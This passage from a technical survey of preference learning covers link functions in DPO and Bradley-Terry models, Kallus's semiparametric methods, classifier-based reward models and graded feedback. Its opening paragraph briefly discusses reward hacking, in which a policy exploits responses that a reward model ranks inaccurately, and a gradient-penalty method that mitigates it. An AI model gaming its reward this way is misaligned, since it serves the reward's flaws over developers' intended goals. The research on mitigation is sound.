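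Another approach keeps the policy away from responses that the reward model ranks inaccurately. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise large gradients during policy training, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. They found that reward models were more accurate on the responses of such policies, and their method achieved higher win rates according to a GPT judge. Developers could combine this penalty with a bounded reward, since the penalty affects which responses the policy produces and the bound limits how much reward it gets for them.

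## Learning when the link is unknown

Reward transformations act on scores that already depend on the developer's choice of link. Instead of choosing a link, the developer can estimate it from the comparisons, as economists have done since the 1980s with people's choices between two options. Kallus adapts their methods to language models. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so the exact link matters much less.

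### One score and an unknown curve

Kallus looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a budget κ. For some positive β, this policy satisfies DPO's equation d = βρ, where d is the reward difference between two responses and ρ is the log-ratio margin. With link F, the chance that people prefer the first response is

F(βρ) = G(ρ), where G(u) = F(βu).

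DPO assumes that F is logistic, so β determines how steeply G rises. If F can be any increasing curve, so can G, and the votes don't determine β and F separately. For example, if F is logistic, a 69% vote corresponds to ρ = 8 when β = 0.1, but to ρ = 0.8 when β = 1. If G is unknown, both margins fit equally well. The model then has one score, ρ, and one unknown curve, G. Econometricians call this a single-index model.

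The KL budget κ replaces β. After training, the developer multiplies the learned log-ratios by a single number, chosen so that the policy's average divergence over a sample of prompts equals κ. For language models, Kallus approximates the rescaled policy by mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models, which works well when the two models are similar.

### Why comparisons need a third response

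The budget fixes the overall scale of the margins but not their relative sizes. Suppose three prompts have only two possible responses each, and people prefer the better one 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. The logistic link gives reward differences of 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20, while the linear link gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both fit the votes perfectly, but the third difference is 5.4 times the first under the logistic link and 4 times the first under the linear link. Policies trained with the two links under the same budget would therefore divide their changes differently among the prompts.

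With three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, as in the chain rule. Two sets of margins that fit equally well can therefore differ only by a constant factor, as in Yellott's proof about links. Comparisons then determine the rewards up to a shift for each prompt and one overall scale, which is enough to determine the policy when the KL budget is fixed.

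Kallus proves this when the responses are varied enough. For every margin u in the range and every small step v, some prompt must have three responses separated by exactly those margins, and all three pairs must be possible comparisons. Labellers don't have to judge three responses to any one prompt, because the policy network can connect what it learns from different prompts. The conclusion therefore depends on the network being able to represent the best policy. If it can't, the methods below may produce different approximations, and their theorems no longer bound the policy's error.

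### Fitting a policy without choosing a curve

The most direct method, PSPO, fits the curve and the policy together. For each candidate policy, it sorts the comparisons by margin and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the votes most probable, averaging neighbouring votes that are out of order. If the first-named response lost, won, lost and won in four comparisons sorted by margin, the fitted probabilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. PSPO then selects the policy whose best curve gives the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy as the data grow, but does not show how fast. The likelihood can also change unevenly as the policy changes, which makes it hard to optimise by gradient descent.

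OSPO, the orthogonalised method, estimates the curve by averaging the votes on comparisons with similar margins, then inserts this estimate into the likelihood. A small error in the curve has only a second-order effect on the policy, so an error of 0.1 contributes on the order of 0.01. For simple classes of policy, the error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n comparisons. But the estimated curve doesn't have to increase, so OSPO can't distinguish a policy from its mirror image, which favours whatever people reject. Kallus corrects this by checking whether the margins correlate positively with the votes.

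RSPO ranks comparisons against each other instead of estimating the link. Let s be the winner's margin over the loser in one comparison, which is negative when the policy favours the loser. For a symmetric link, RSPO maximises how often the values of s from two comparisons have a positive sum. A large negative margin reduces this frequency more than a small one because it outweighs more of the positive margins, so the method learns about distances as well as order.

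RSPO's guarantee can be much weaker than OSPO's. In an example with a moderately complex class of policies, Kallus finds that the error bound after n comparisons shrinks like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO.

Counting positive sums also gives no gradient, so in practice RSPO minimises log(1 + exp(−(s1 + s2))) over pairs of comparisons. This loss uses the logistic curve again, and the theorem doesn't cover it. If all the votes concern one pair of responses and a share p of them agree, the margin that minimises the loss is log(p/(1 − p)), the same as for DPO with β = 1, and it is still infinite when the votes are unanimous.

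*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) works without a known link by collecting new comparisons during training. The algorithm changes the policy slightly, and evaluators compare a batch of responses from each version. The policy then moves towards the version that wins the majority. The method requires a smooth, symmetric, increasing link with a positive slope at zero. A steeper slope there gives a faster guaranteed rate of convergence, and the shape of the tails hardly matters.

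The algorithm still needs information about the size of rewards, which it gets from the evaluators. The model assumes evaluators judge the average reward of a whole batch. With one response per batch, the majority would choose the policy that wins more often, even if its average reward is lower. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

### Experiments with a non-logistic link

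Kallus first tested the methods on simulated problems with ten possible responses, a uniform reference policy and a small neural network as the policy. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, with votes drawn from

F(d) = 1/2 · σ(4(d − s)) + 1/2 · σ(4(d + s)).

This link would result if half the labellers were biased towards the first response and half against it, each by an amount s. When s = 0, the link is logistic, and a reward difference of 1 gives a 98% preference. When s = 1.5, the same difference gives only 56%, but a difference of 2 gives 94%.

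Over 1,000 repetitions with a KL budget of 0.2, all the methods did well at s = 0. DPO's average reward fell as s rose to 1.5. RSPO was robust to small shifts, but its reward also fell at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO's average reward was lower but almost unaffected by the shift.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after light training on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The model generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the "true" rewards. Kallus rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1 and drew votes from the same family of curves without the factor of 4. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods gave similar rewards when the link was logistic, but DPO fell behind as the shift grew. RSPO was the most stable of the three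 alternatives.

This is weak evidence about full-scale training. The gradient steps in each run used only 400 comparisons. The results are averages over four runs, tested on 64 of the training prompts, and Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively.

Neither experiment tests extreme rewards. In the simulation, the share of dissenters falls like exp(−4d) for large d, whatever the value of s, so the shift changes the middle of the curve but the tail stays exponential. In the Qwen3 experiment, a 99% preference would require a reward difference of at least 4.6 standard deviations, so there should be hardly any near-unanimous comparisons. The experiments support estimating the link when the assumed one is wrong in the middle, but they don't show what happens if people follow a Cauchy or capped link.

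### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities, since picking the best of several answers depends only on how they rank. They call a reward model order-consistent if it preserves the true ranking.

An alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser, and the classifier learns to predict the label from a single response. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. The classifier can put a pair in the wrong order only if it misclassifies at least one of the two responses, so the rate of ordering errors is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. Developers can also use methods such as decision trees, which don't fit easily into the Bradley-Terry set-up.

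Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the researchers measured success by how much the scores from those models rose when the trained model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

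The simulated labellers followed a logistic curve, so the classifiers' success isn't evidence against the Bradley-Terry link. The classifiers must have had another advantage, such as being easier to fit to noisy labels.

A classifier can also get the order wrong if responses face different opponents. A mediocre response that labellers only compare with random characters always wins, so a classifier gives it a high score. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the opponent's score. Random pairing, as in these experiments, mostly avoids this problem.

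Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons could in principle determine the offset between prompts, which ordinary preference data do not. But a person may not know how to compare an explanation of the sky with advice on tax, even though a reward model can always compare their scores.

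Even when the classifier gets the order right, it changes the distances between rewards. For example, if three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and opponents are drawn equally from the same three, their average win rates are 26%, 42% and 83%, with log-odds of −1.05, −0.34 and 1.55. The gap between the best two responses falls from 4 to 1.9, while the gap between the worst two falls only from 1 to 0.7.

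A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the distances between rewards. Suppose a bad, a good and an excellent response have true rewards of 0, 3 and 4, and an order-consistent model scores them 0, 1 and 4. Picking the highest-scoring response gives the same result with either set of numbers. But with a uniform reference and a KL budget of 0.45, the best policy under the true rewards gives the bad response 1.3% of the time. The best policy under the model's scores gives it 7.4% of the time, because the model scores the good response close to the bad one. Adjusting the penalty weight β can't correct this, since both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference.

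The order is enough if the developer trains the policy on ranks, because ranks don't depend on distances. Sun and colleagues' argument doesn't hold for other KL-penalised objectives, which their experiments don't test. They chose best-of-500 sampling partly because training a separate policy for each of 12,000 set-ups would have been impractical. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes a related distinction between what reward a dataset determines and whether that reward leads to good results in later training.

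### Where the comparisons run out

Estimating the link still requires assumptions about its extremes. The theory in Kallus assumes that margins stay within a fixed limit, and the proofs keep vote shares some distance from 0 and 1, which excludes unanimous preferences.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting scores and fitting a non-decreasing curve, much as PSPO does. This method improved some predictions for football, baseball and tennis. The fitted curve is flat beyond the largest score difference in the data. It can also give an outcome a probability of exactly zero, which makes the usual log loss infinite if that outcome occurs. Yamasaki ranks players by their average predicted chance of winning instead of their scores, because score differences on a flat part of the curve may not affect the predictions.

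If the 50 comparisons with the largest margins all favour the same side, a non-decreasing fit gives that side a probability of 1 there. But 50 unanimous votes would occur about 5% of the time even if the true probability were only 94%, so the votes are compatible with any logistic reward difference from about 2.8 upwards.

On the flat part of the curve, a larger margin doesn't change the likelihood. This stops scores from drifting upward during training, but it also removes information about how large they should be. In the Qwen3 experiment, PSPO and OSPO mixed 5% of a logistic curve into their estimates to avoid flat regions. Where the estimated curve is flat, the gradient then comes from the logistic part, so training again assumes a logistic link at extreme margins.

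Intermediate responses can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose there are 11 responses, each of which beats the previous one 75% of the time. Under any link, the reward gap between the first and last responses is ten times the gap that produces a 75% preference. Under the logistic link, 1,000 votes on each of the ten steps would measure the total gap with a standard error of about 2%, while comparing the first and last directly would produce only about one dissenting vote in 59,000. This approach requires a single reward scale that explains every step, and labellers need responses to compare all the way up that scale. It gives no information about a new response that scores above all the responses compared.

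Another solution is to assume that scores have a maximum. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this by giving each response a distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The chance of preferring a response is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's. Optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" connect parts of the scale to absolute quality. Adding them raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, though this doesn't measure whether a rating has the same meaning across prompts. The designer chooses the maximum, and training pushes preferred responses towards it, so two excellent responses can end up with nearly the same score even if people clearly prefer one.

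### Graded answers

Labellers could supply more information by saying how much better a response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference but discarded the two weakest and merged the others. They propose converting each grade into a probability Z and minimising

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d).

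One suggestion is to tell labellers, for example, that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The loss for that answer is lowest at a reward difference of d = 1.10, whereas the loss for a single binary vote keeps falling as d goes to infinity. The method assumes that the average grade for each pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response.

If this assumption holds, finer grades reduce noise. Liu and colleagues tested this by labeling about 80,000 comparisons with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They converted its score differences into probabilities with the logistic curve, then drew grades with the correct average. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

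| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option. On test pairs from the original dataset, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The simulated labellers satisfied the method's assumption exactly and the link was correct, so the experiment shows what ideal grades could achieve but doesn't test whether people's grades are good enough.

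Ties had a clearer effect on the reward scale. In a second experiment with 32,768 comparisons, the Gemma model's test loss was 6.48 with no ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the comparisons were ties. The Llama model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. A model that predicts 50% for every pair gets 0.69, so the Gemma model without ties was far too confident, although it ranked 94% of the test pairs correctly. The loss on a tie is lowest at d = 0, so ties pull scores together and counteract the upward drift from one-sided votes. Too many ties remove the signal, and with only ties, both models ranked pairs no better than chance.

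In theory, grades could also help with near-unanimous pairs. The five-level experiment used the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For the average grade to be correct, labellers would have to choose 0.8 about 5% of the time on a 99% pair and 0.5% of the time on a 99.9% pair, and choose 1 otherwise. Grades of 0.8 would then be five times as common as dissenting votes, so fewer labels would be needed to tell the two pairs apart. But real labellers are unlikely to choose grades at such precise rates, and there is still no finite reward difference that best fits the top grade.

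People may also use "slightly better" to describe how strong their own preference is, instead of how many others share it. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone prefers the clean one, but only slightly. Labellers would then choose "slightly better" almost every time, and the loss would set d near 1.10, although a 99% vote implies 4.6. This violates the assumption that grades match vote shares, but it may give a more useful reward, because treating a typo as a serious fault would do little to improve the policy. Binary votes can't distinguish a slight preference that nearly everyone shares from a strong one, whichever link is used.
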